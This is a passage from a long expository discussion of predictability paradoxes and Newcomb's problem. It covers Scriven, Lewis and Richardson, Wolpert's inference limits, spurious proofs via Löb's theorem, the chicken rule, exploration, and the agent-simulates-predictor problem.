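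Rummens and Cuypers find a different mistake in the proof. Scriven confuses what follows from the information with what the predictor can derive from it. He concludes that the information doesn't imply a correct forecast, but in a deterministic universe a complete description of the past and the laws of nature does imply what the person will do. The predictor just can't derive this and act on it in time without changing the outcome.

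### Can both sides finish calculating?

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied to Scriven a year later in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They accept that the agent will defy any forecast she can work out, but point out that Scriven assumed, without saying so, that both sides can finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it needed a faster computer. The agent can't deliberately defy the forecast if she runs out of time before working it out. The amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other does.

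They call the hidden assumption the Compatibility Premise. It holds that the predictor and the agent can both have enough computation to finish, given how much the other has. The premise fails if, for example, each needs one more step than the other has. Let p be the number of steps the predictor can take and a the number the agent can take. The predictor finishes only if p ≥ a + 1, and the agent finishes only if a ≥ p + 1. Together, these conditions require p ≥ p + 2, which is impossible.

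| Predictor's steps | Agent's steps | Who finishes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | The predictor, which needs 51 | The forecast is right |
| 50 | 100 | The agent, who needs 51 | The predictor has to guess, and she can work out the guess and defy it |
| 100 | 100 | Neither, since each needs 101 | The predictor guesses, and she can't work out its guess |

Both sides could finish if their requirements were different. For example, if each side needed 10 steps plus half as many as the other has, 20 steps each would be enough. Lewis and Richardson compare the question to an arms race, which stops only if there are levels of armament that satisfy both countries.

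Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept Scriven's premise that the predictor and the agent can both have enough time to finish their calculations, and they count its leading to his conclusion as a reason to reject it. This seems circular, but there is a better reason to reject the premise when both sides are programs. If the predictor reached the correct answer and the agent had time to copy and reverse it, the answer would be both correct and incorrect, so no pair of computing budgets can allow both.

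Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to miss because "both can in principle do enough to finish" is ambiguous. It can mean that the predictor could finish against any given agent if it had enough time, and that the agent could do the same against any given predictor. Both claims are harmless. Scriven needs the other meaning, that the two could finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson grant him that for every predictor there could be an agent who defeats it, as the diagonal argument also shows. But he wants a single agent who defeats every predictor, and his comparison with Gödel's theorem supports only the weaker claim.

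Scriven could reply that the agent has no limit and keeps calculating until she has the forecast. Any predictor with a finite limit would then fail against her. But Lewis and Richardson answer that if an agent can be unlimited, so can a predictor. With two unlimited calculators, neither can stop first, because the other would then catch up and both would have finished. So both go on forever, like S and the agent who tries to run it on herself. Lewis and Richardson accept that an agent could have any finite limit, but they deny that anyone could calculate without end.

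### Does a deadline rescue Scriven's argument?

Rummens and Cuypers don't think the paradox of predictability depends on speed. If the predictor and the agent both have finite speed, they say, we can suppose that the agent is faster, and the predictor will fail. If both are infinitely fast, the forecast alternates between two answers and never settles. The predictor succeeds only if it is infinitely fast and the agent isn't, and even then it must wait until the last moment, which Rummens and Cuypers rule out by setting a deadline for the forecast.

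An agent who must act by a deadline can still falsify a forecast if she can read it. Reading it and doing the opposite might take her two steps, however many steps the predictor took to produce it. Rummens and Cuypers had this case in mind when they wrote the equation P = f(P).

But a deadline isn't enough in Scriven's version, where the agent has to calculate the forecast. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 steps a second and must write down its forecast after 100 seconds, or 100,000 steps. The agent takes 10 steps a second and chooses an hour after the deadline, so she can take 37,000 steps in her 3,700 seconds. If she has no shortcut, she can't repeat the predictor's calculation, but the predictor has had time to simulate all of her steps. If she had three hours after the deadline, she could take 109,000 steps and would have the advantage. The deadline determines how much calculation each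 side can do, and the result then depends on the contest that Lewis and Richardson described.

The same equation describes both cases, so Rummens and Cuypers say it makes no real difference whether the agent hears the forecast or works it out. But an agent who works out the forecast satisfies the equation only if she has enough computing power.

### Is the paradox a halting problem?

In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács writes that the philosopher Victor Gijsbers thinks the paradox of predictability has the same structure as Turing's proof. On this view, it doesn't matter whether anyone reveals the forecast or whether the predictor is part of the universe. Even an external predictor has to calculate the future from the universe's initial state and laws. If something inside the universe can carry out the same calculation and do the opposite of the result, the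 external predictor will be wrong.

Rummens and Cuypers argued that an agent can't defy an external forecast, since all she knows about the forecast is that it matches her own act. Gijsbers has a good answer if the agent can also run the external predictor's method and finish before she acts. Suppose she has to choose at noon, and the external predictor works through the universe's history moment by moment up to noon. That calculation includes every step of her own attempt to copy it, so she can't complete it in time. The external predictor foresees both that she will run out of time and what she will do next. Gijsbers therefore seems to need an assumption much like the one Lewis and Richardson found in Scriven.

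Takács reports that Rummens rejected Gijsbers's explanation as an artificial construction with no bearing on human agents. The simplest examples of the paradox also count against the explanation. A predictor that writes 0 by default fails against a contrapredictive agent, even though anyone can compute that she will choose 1.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, thinks the halting problem is irrelevant to the paradox, which concerns choices that people make at a definite time. He says the state of a program after a trillion steps is predictable, and so is the state of a deterministic physical system after a trillion years, but whether something will ever happen may be unpredictable. He imagines an immortal person and asks whether she will ever say the word "abibliophobia". Someone could simulate the next thousand years of her life without hearing it and still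 not know whether she will say it the year after.

Syrakos blames the paradox on the predictor's instructions. In his example, a falling row of dominoes will topple the last one unless a heavy block props it up. The predictor must use the block to announce its forecast, propping up the last domino to forecast that it will fall and moving the block out of the way to forecast that it will stand. It is unsurprising that a domino can't fall while a block holds it up, and Syrakos thinks the task seems paradoxical only because the block's position is called a prediction.

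He also imagines a computer that moves the block itself and simulates the whole room, including its own workings. The simulation gets stuck when the block has to move, because the move depends on a forecast that the computer hasn't finished. If the computer guesses and then corrects the guess, it never halts, because it keeps alternating between "fall" and "stand". But after trying both answers, it could establish that neither works. Nothing here is undecidable, which supports Syrakos and Rummens against Gijsbers.

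Syrakos is also right that Turing's theorem doesn't apply to a choice with a time limit, but the diagonal argument with a limit of N steps does apply. It shows that a predictor limited to N steps is wrong about some agents who take only slightly more steps. When the agent calculates the forecast, as Scriven imagined, this argument explains the predictor's failure better than either the halting theorem or the predictor's instructions.

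### A limit that computing power can't remove

David Wolpert, who with a coauthor divided Newcomb's problem into two games, also proved a limit that doesn't depend on speed. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) starts from the set U of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on this set. For a history u, X(u) describes how someone has set the device up, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. This definition covers devices that observe or remember as well as those that predict. A device infers a feature of the world if, for every possible value of the feature, some way of setting the device up guarantees that it correctly answers whether the feature has that value.

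Every device fails to infer something. Ask it whether its own answer will be "no". The correct answer is −Y(u), so the device would be right only if

Y(u) = −Y(u)

This is impossible, because Y(u) is either 1 or −1.

The same problem can arise with a question that seems to be about something else. In a deterministic, classical universe, each possible state at noon in which the device displays "yes" evolves into a particular state at one o'clock. Suppose the device must answer at noon whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside the set of these later states. Either answer will be wrong, because the universe will be inside the set if the device displays "yes" and outside it if the device displays "no".

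The device would still fail if it could solve the halting problem, or if someone had programmed the correct answer into it beforehand. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) adds that faster-than-light signals wouldn't help either. He calls such results "Laplace demon theorems", after Laplace's imagined intelligence that could calculate the whole future, and admits that their proofs are almost trivial.

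Wolpert's theorem about pairs of devices is closer to the contest between predictor and agent. Suppose that neither device's set-up restricts the other's. If the first device can infer the second's answers, some set-up guarantees that Y₁ = Y₂. If the second can infer the first's answers, some set-up guarantees that Y₂ = −Y₁, because the second must be able to answer correctly whether the first's answer is "no". Both set-ups could be used at once, but then Y₁ = −Y₁, which is impossible, so at most one device can infer the other. Lewis and Richardson reached a similar conclusion by counting steps, which also let them say which side would win.

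Wolpert also proves that for any feature of the world, some possible device can infer it. Another device can therefore answer the question that defeats the first, just as another predictor can be right about D. The question that defeats a given device is always connected to that device's own answer. Newcomb's predictor faces this difficulty only if the agent makes her choice depend on the forecast.

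### Does Newcomb's predictor have to solve the halting problem?

In a discussion titled *Newcomb's Problem* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter compared the predictor, which the forum calls Omega, to a program that solves the halting problem. The commenter argued that no algorithm can predict what an arbitrary agent does, because such an algorithm would lead to a contradiction. Another objection was that if the agent's decision procedure simulates Omega, and Omega simulates the decision procedure, neither will ever finish.

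The first objection is correct about a predictor that must always answer and must be right about every possible agent. But the usual statement of Newcomb's problem requires only a predictor with an excellent record and an agent who will choose at some point. If she has an hour to decide, a predictor that can simulate that hour doesn't need to know whether she would otherwise have thought forever. The predictor could even be a machine that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, in which case an agent who was an ordinary program couldn't contain a working copy of it.

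If the agent and the predictor each try to simulate the other to the end, the simulation may never finish. The predictor can avoid this by having more time than the agent, who must eventually stop simulating and choose. Sometimes two programs can also each prove what the other will do without running it.

*Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes an agent whose reasoning goes in a circle. If she expects that only the transparent box contains money, she will take only the opaque one. An accurate predictor would then have filled both boxes, so she can take both. But if she is going to take both, the predictor would have left the opaque box empty, and her reasoning starts over. A commenter replied that this misunderstands Newcomb's original set-up, in which the contents are already fixed and the agent doesn't know the forecast, so she can't react to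 it.

An agent with enough computing power to work out the forecast may still gain nothing by defying it. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the opaque box only if it can establish, within its time limit, that the agent will take just that box. If she runs the predictor and does the opposite of what it forecasts, it can never establish this, because she would respond to a forecast of one-boxing by taking both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty. She works this out, takes only that box to prove the forecast wrong, and gets nothing, while an agent who took both boxes would have got $1,000.

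## Agents that can predict their own choice

An agent that knows its own program may be able to predict itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, a contrapredictive agent, and then supposes that he is his own predictor, inclined to defy whatever he forecasts about himself. Even an agent without this inclination can lose the ability to compare an act with the alternatives if it is certain that it will perform that act.

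### Dividing by zero

The usual definition of P(s | a), the probability in EDT's formula, is P(s and a) divided by P(a). Suppose an agent in front of Newcomb's boxes is certain that it will take both. Its probability of one-boxing is zero, so

P(full | one box) = P(full and one box) / P(one box) = 0/0

which has no value. The agent can't calculate what one-boxing is worth, so it can't check that two-boxing is better.

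Demski and Garrabrant point out that self-prediction is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The output of a deterministic program is a logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that knew its own code would always know its choice. Real agents aren't ideal reasoners, but they may still work out what they will do.

One way to avoid the division is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by a ratio, an approach Hájek prefers in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. P(full | one box) can then be 0.99 even if P(one box) is zero. But it can also be 0.01, and the laws of probability don't favour either number. An agent with the wrong number may never take just one box, which is the act that would correct it.

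### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs, A and U, each of which can refer to the code of both. The agent's program has three lines:

1. For a long but limited time, look for proofs of statements like "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
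2. If one of the proofs has x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The universe's program has two:

1. If A() = 10, pay $10.
2. If A() = 5, pay $5.

The agent uses its first line to work out what each bill would bring. On the second line, it takes the $5 only if it has proved that the $5 pays more. Otherwise, it reaches the third line and takes the $10. If the proof search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

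This happens partly because, in formal logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. Once the agent takes the $5, A() = 10 is false, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" are both true.

The other part of the explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem states that, for any statement P,

□(□P → P) → □P

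By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The system can therefore prove this implication only for statements it can prove anyway, even though the implication may seem obvious for every statement.

Now let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search will find a proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
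2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the two programs alone, which gives □(□P → P).
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although P is true and the proof contains no error. The agent's mistake is using P to judge what it would get by taking the $10 bill. The second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take that bill. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent has no false belief to discover.

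The problem is partly due to the program's design, because the agent takes the $5 after finding a proof and the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts the first proofs it finds about the two bills and takes whichever looks better. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the direct proof of the payoffs is very short. But if the universe reaches the same payoffs by a long calculation, a direct proof has to follow that calculation, while a spurious proof can bypass it and may be the first that the agent finds.

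### The same fault in Newcomb's problem

Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, a post on LessWrong, wrote Newcomb's problem as a program. The agent outputs 1 to take the opaque box and 2 to take both. In slightly different notation, the program is:

```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() is 2, otherwise 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() is 2, otherwise 0
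    return opaque + extra
```

The first line is the predictor, which runs the agent's program to decide whether to fill the opaque box. The second is the agent's actual choice. Both lines run the same code, so the prediction is always right. Write A for the agent's output and U for its winnings. Two statements follow whatever the agent's code is, provided that it outputs 1 or 2:

A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000

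A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000

An agent that proves these statements and acts on them takes one box. But if the agent takes both boxes, the statement "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0" is also true. Suppose the agent proves this statement first, together with "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000". It then compares $0 with $1,000 and takes both boxes, without using the dominance argument or doubting the predictor. This choice makes the spurious statement true.

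Nesov's example depends on a contrived proof system that puts these two statements at the start of its list, and an ordinary system might not behave this way. The example still shows that an agent can choose badly even when every statement it proves is true, so its designer has to control which statements it proves first.

### The chicken rule

The remedy uses the diagonal argument from the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Under a policy that researchers call the chicken rule, the agent immediately does any act that it proves it won't do. With two options, this means that if the agent proves it will do one, it does the other.

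The simplest version gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that can report in one step whether a proof system S proves a given statement. No ordinary program can always do this, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. The agent then follows these steps:

1. For each act a, ask the oracle whether S proves that A ≠ a.
2. If S proves this for some act, do that act at once.
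3. Otherwise, compare the acts using what S proves about their payoffs, and do the best one.

If S proves only truths, the agent never uses step 2. A proof that A ≠ 1 would make the agent output 1, so S would have proved something false. S therefore can't rule out either act.

This also rules out the spurious statement. S proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000". If it also proved "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0", it would prove A ≠ 1, because U can't have two values. S can't prove A ≠ 1, so it can't prove the spurious statement. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

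Nesov also gives a finite version that needs no oracle. Let L be long enough to include the honest proofs of both payoff statements. The agent searches proofs in order of length and takes N steps to cover every proof up to length L. It will have decided by then, so it has to avoid predicting itself only for those N steps. Before deciding, it runs S for N steps and contradicts any prediction it finds about its own act.

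To exclude spurious statements as well, the agent must extend this check to a larger number of steps, M, enough to cover proofs slightly longer than 2L. Suppose "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0" had a proof no longer than L. Combining it with the genuine proof about one-boxing would give a proof of A ≠ 1 only slightly longer than 2L. The agent would find that proof during the check and take one box, so S would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if S is sound, no spurious statement has a proof short enough to mislead the agent.

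The longer check takes much more computation. If there are 10²⁰ possible proofs up to length L, there are roughly 10⁴⁰ up to twice that length. The designer also has to know L in advance. The commenter endoself objected that the number of steps in the check is part of the agent's own program, so increasing it could lengthen proofs about the agent. That would increase L, and the check would have to be longer still.

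Vladimir_Nesov conceded that this could happen, though it doesn't in his Newcomb program, where the honest proofs don't require examining the agent's code. If the predictor reasoned about that code instead of running it, the proofs might depend on the length of the check, and a sufficient length might not exist. He also hopes to use a version of the rule when the agent can out-compute the predictor.

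Some agents don't need the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a proof-based version of UDT that also relies on an oracle. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it could prove that it won't take some act, it could also prove that this act leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false assumption. It would then have to take that act, contradicting the proof, or find another act that really does lead to the best outcome. Spurious proofs made the $10 bill look worthless in the five-and-ten problem, but here they would make the neglected act look ideal, so they can't make the agent avoid it.

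This protection works only when the algorithm is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the algorithm to a simple agent that always plays Low and gets 1, when Medium would have got it 2 and High 3. The algorithm can prove that this agent never plays Medium, so it can also prove that if the agent plays Medium, it gets 3. If the algorithm considers Medium before High, it picks Medium as the best act. The algorithm also needs to prove exactly what each act leads to. When outcomes are uncertain, it would have to use probabilities conditional on acts, including acts with a probability of zero.

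### A little doubt, or an occasional random act

No real agent can be certain of its hardware, so it may never give any of its possible acts a probability of exactly zero. Demski and Garrabrant think this often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously about that case.

Even when the probabilities are well defined, they may be misleading. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would take the path on the right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth $5 and the right path $10, but a damaged agent goes on to do $1,000 worth of harm. Given that the agent goes right, it is almost certainly damaged, so EDT values going right at about −$990. A working agent that follows EDT therefore keeps going left, even though it would get $5 more by going right.

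Another remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent tries each act at random with some small probability ε. If it faces similar problems often enough, it can learn what each act leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. A good way to ensure this is to have the agent choose a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which makes exploration a probabilistic analogue of the chicken rule.

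Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why the agent has to perform the act and not merely think it possible. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like prices in a market, where simple programs called traders bet on the statements and gain influence when they win.

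Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the $5 bill pays $5 and the $10 bill pays less. These bets are conditional, so the market cancels any bet about a bill that the agent doesn't take. The trader is rich enough to set the prices, and the agent believes the prices, so it takes the $5. The trader's bet on the $5 bill was correct, and the market cancels the other, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Garrabrant's first obstacle is that the agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take, so experience can't correct its beliefs about them.

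One reader suggested making the market assign every act at least a small probability. Another replied that the trader would still lose nothing unless the agent sometimes took the $10. Readers also pointed out that the rich trader is a worst case, and that a logical inductor that always accepts proven statements would get this example right. The obstacle is more serious when the agent can't prove what its acts lead to and has to learn from experience.

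An agent that explores learns to take the $10 in this example, apart from the rare rounds when it explores. In other problems, a single random act could be a disaster. Even a harmless random act can give misleading evidence, because its consequences may differ from those of doing the same thing consistently. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read its source code. Stealing at random might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or might excuse it as a one-off, but an agent that steals consistently won't get the job.

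Garrabrant describes a similar failure against a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. Suppose, for example, that the agent keeps whichever bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability the predictor assigned to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would earn about $105 a round. But the predictor doesn't know when the agent will explore, so the bonus in any round is the same whichever bill the agent takes. By exploring, the agent therefore learns that the $10 bill always pays $5 more, and it starts taking that bill. The predictor comes to expect this, and the agent earns only about $10 a round.

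This is CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. Random exploration breaks the link between the prediction and the act, just as an intervention does in a causal diagram. If the predictor could foresee the random acts, the link would be restored, and the agent would learn from exploring to take the $5.

### Can people assign probabilities to their own choices?

Some philosophers think people shouldn't assign probabilities to acts they are still deliberating about. Wolfgang Spohn, whom Hájek quotes, wrote in 1977 that almost anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control. Spohn also argued that such probabilities are useless, since a person chooses the act she likes best regardless of how probable it was.

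*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) gives an argument about betting. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she orders red. She controls both her order and whether she takes the bet, so she would pay any price up to $10 and then order red. If her probability of ordering red is the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, it is 10/10, or 1, which means she is certain that she will order red.

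Levi holds that an act is a real option only if the person thinks she might do it. The diner would therefore have only one option, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He thinks she can have probabilities for her acts without contradiction, but that they are useless for deliberating and she shouldn't use them to set betting odds.

Hájek replies that a bet can change the probability it is supposed to measure. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it. The diner's bet shows what she would do once she had money on red, which may differ from what she expected beforehand. He adds that she can be certain she will order red and still be able to order white, and that she can be sure she will choose rationally before working out which choice is rational.

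Hájek gives an everyday case in which assigning probabilities to one's own choices seems natural. Someone is torn between jobs at two universities when one of them raises its offer by $10,000. She may well think she is now more likely to take that job, even though she is still deliberating. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), Joyce goes further by arguing that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency. He also denies that CDT requires anyone to have them.

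Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend part of Levi's view by comparing deliberation to other changes of mind. In their example, the detective Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler was guilty, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. The 75% no longer represents her view, and she hasn't yet replaced it. Liu and Price think that a person deliberating about her own act is in a similar position, and that much of the dispute is about whether to call the old figure a probability.

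Levi concludes from his view that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem and creates no real conflict between EDT and CDT. Suppose that 90% of the people whom the predictor expected to one-box did so, along with 10% of the others. To work out how likely the box is to be full if she takes only that box, an agent needs a probability for each forecast. If she assigns 0.5 to each, her probability of one-boxing must be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which Levi forbids.

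But Levi accepts theories that start from the probabilities of outcomes given each act. Neal's version of the problem provides these by specifying how likely the prediction is to be right given either choice. EDT can then value both acts without assigning a probability to either. The chicken rule is also less strict than Levi's ban, because it prevents an agent from proving what it will do but lets the agent consider one act more likely than another.

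### When the past and the laws settle the act

Even someone who can't predict her own choice may believe that something has already settled it. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature together amount to a perfect predictor. Ahmed used this idea against CDT in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. In the paper's example, Suzie, who believes in determinism, must choose between two bets on whether yesterday's state of the world would cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if so and loses $1 if not. Bet 2 wins $1 if so and loses $10 if not.

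Bet 1 is better whether or not yesterday's state of the world causes Suzie to take Bet 2, and she can't affect that state, so CDT seems to recommend Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, yesterday's state didn't cause her to take Bet 2, and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, yesterday's state did cause her to take it, and she wins $1.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turned this kind of case into a general proof. A woman thinks that D, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, is more likely true than false. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, implies that she now raises her hand. She faces two problems:

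- In the first, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She wants only to endorse a truth or deny a falsehood.
- In the second, she gets a large prize M if H is true, whatever she does, and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down.

It seems that she should raise her hand in the first problem, because she thinks D is true. A causal decision theorist will want her to keep it down in the second, which is a Newcomb problem with the past in place of the boxes. Elga shows that a theory can't recommend both if it values acts by their expected payoff on the supposition that she does them and uses the same probabilities in each problem. Label the probabilities as follows:

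| | H and D true | Only H true | Only D true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, she raises her hand exactly when H is true. In the first problem, raising her hand succeeds with probability a and keeping it down succeeds with probability d + f, so the recommendation requires a > d + f. In the second, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Keeping it down must be better however small T is compared with M, so a + b ≤ d. Then a ≤ d, which contradicts a > d + f.

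If M is large enough, EDT avoids the contradiction by recommending that she raise her hand in both problems. Defenders of CDT have to avoid it another way. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) argues that the woman needn't end up with the same probabilities in both problems, because the prizes affect what she expects to do. In Fusco's example, a woman lives in Hoboken, New Jersey. An excellent predictor has left $10 there if it expected her to stay, or $15 in nearby Secaucus if it expected her to go there. She starts out 75% sure that it expected her to stay, so under CDT staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. She leans towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, so she stays.

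Suppose instead that the predictor has paid $20 into her bank account if it predicted she would stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless of its prediction. This is a Newcomb problem, and under CDT she goes to Secaucus. She began both problems with the same probabilities, but deliberation moved them in opposite directions. Fusco thinks the same can happen in Elga's two problems, with the woman becoming confident of H in the first and doubting it in the second.

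The New Jersey example is convincing, but it is less clear that the reply works for Elga's problems. If the woman's choice can't affect the past, H should have the same probability in both rows of the table, so that a + b = d. Then a can't be greater than d + f, whatever probabilities she ends up with, so raising her hand is never the better act, even in the first problem. Raising her hand becomes better if she holds the probability of D fixed instead, but Elga proves that she can't hold both probabilities fixed while thinking D more likely true than false. Fusco doesn't say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the woman had acted otherwise. Fusco's defence seems to need the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second.

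According to Fusco, Joyce answers that if D is true, one of the woman's acts is impossible and she has no real decision to make. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes changing CDT so that the agent evaluates each act assuming the act is compatible with everything her decision doesn't affect. For Suzie, Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if she loses $1, and Bet 2 only if she wins $1, so she should take Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem with a fallible predictor, each act is compatible with both a full box and an empty one, so the usual argument for two-boxing still applies.

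### Looking at the problem from outside

Anyone who reads the five-and-ten problem can see that the agent should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because the reader is outside the agent's universe. The reader can put one program into that universe and see it get $5, then put in another and see it get $10. To do this, the reader must already have divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the difficulty.

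The agent can't swap itself for another program. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* gives the example of an agent that follows UDT and always takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It makes little sense to ask how much this agent would have won by taking both boxes, because its program never takes both. An outside observer can still compare it with agents that take both.

People don't seem to have this trouble with money on a table. Someone about to take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, and may conclude that she would "have to be blind" to do so. That conclusion is absurd but harmless, because she takes the $10 anyway. A program that takes the $5 can have an equally absurd belief about taking the $10, and that belief will never be proved wrong as long as the program leaves the $10 on the table.

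## Agents that can compute what the predictor will say

Extra computing power can leave an agent worse off in Newcomb's problem, because the agent may want the predictor to foresee one-boxing, which is how it gets the million. Lewis and Richardson's argument suggests instead that the side with more computing power has the advantage, since an agent that works out the forecast can defy it.

### A game that the better predictor loses

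*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is a program that can simulate the human in full. The program follows UDT, the theory that an agent should follow the policy that looked best in advance.

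The human can't simulate the program, but she has heard that it is a very good predictor. She expects it to predict whatever she writes and choose the best reply, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, the most it can write without taking the total above 10. She shouldn't write 10, because the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

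The program might have done better without its simulation. If she knew that it always wrote 5, she would do best to write 5 too. But once it has calculated that she will write 9, writing 5 would leave both of them with nothing. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that being better at prediction can harm an agent. They credit the game to Vladimir Slepnev, though a participant in Chris_Leong's discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2018) couldn't find it in Slepnev's work and claimed to have invented the game.

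Readers of Gram_Stone's post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) compared the game to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who always foresees the other's choice has to swerve for anyone who won't. One reader said that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent. Another explained that being predictable works like a binding commitment. The program has no reason to hold out for more when it can predict that the human won't give way.

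The program's foresight doesn't have to be perfect for the human to do better by asking for more. In Gram_Stone's smaller version, the two requests can't total more than $3, and the human's real choice is between asking for $1 and $2. Suppose the program foresees her choice with probability p and asks for whatever is left. Asking for $1 gets her $1 for certain. Asking for $2 gets her $2 if the program foresees it and nothing otherwise, so it is worth $2p on average. She should ask for $2 whenever p is above ½.

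As one reader objected, the human also predicts the program perfectly, but she uses a different method. The program runs a model of her, while she relies on one general fact about what kind of program it is. She doesn't get her number by following the program's calculation step by step, so the program treats that number as fixed and does the best it can with what remains.

### A Newcomb problem for a powerful agent

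Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem with the same difficulty. Slepnev published a formal version in 2011, and researchers call the problem agent simulates predictor (ASP). The predictor can't run the agent. It knows only the agent's decision theory and roughly how much computing power the agent has, and it reasons from those facts. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole program before choosing.

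Once the agent has done so, it is certain of the forecast, and supposing that it takes one box or two doesn't change this. If the calculation shows that the opaque box is full, then

P(full | one box) = P(full | two boxes) = 1

and if it shows that the box is empty, both probabilities are 0. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor doesn't need to simulate anything to foresee this. It can go through the reasoning in this paragraph, conclude that such an agent will two-box, and leave the box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000. A one-line program that always takes one box would have left with a million.

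UDT was meant to prevent this kind of loss by using the probabilities from before the agent looked, and it does so with transparent boxes. In ASP, however, the agent calculates the forecast from the predictor's program instead of observing it. Standard probability theory gives the result of a calculation a probability of 0 or 1 from the start, so UDT has no earlier state of uncertainty to use.

### Knowing the forecast and trusting it

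Patrick LaVictoire constructed two formal cases that show when an agent can avoid this trap. They use two standard sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC. PA contains the basic laws of whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is strong enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics, and it can prove that everything PA proves about numbers is true. By Gödel's theorem, PA can't even prove that ZFC is free of contradictions.

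Either the agent or the predictor reasons with ZFC but can search only proofs up to some large length N, while the other reasons with PA and can search proofs of any length. The agent considers the possible payoffs from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. For each, it looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to that payoff, and it performs the first act for which it finds one. If it finds no such proof, it takes both boxes. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. It fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent one-boxes, and otherwise leaves it empty.

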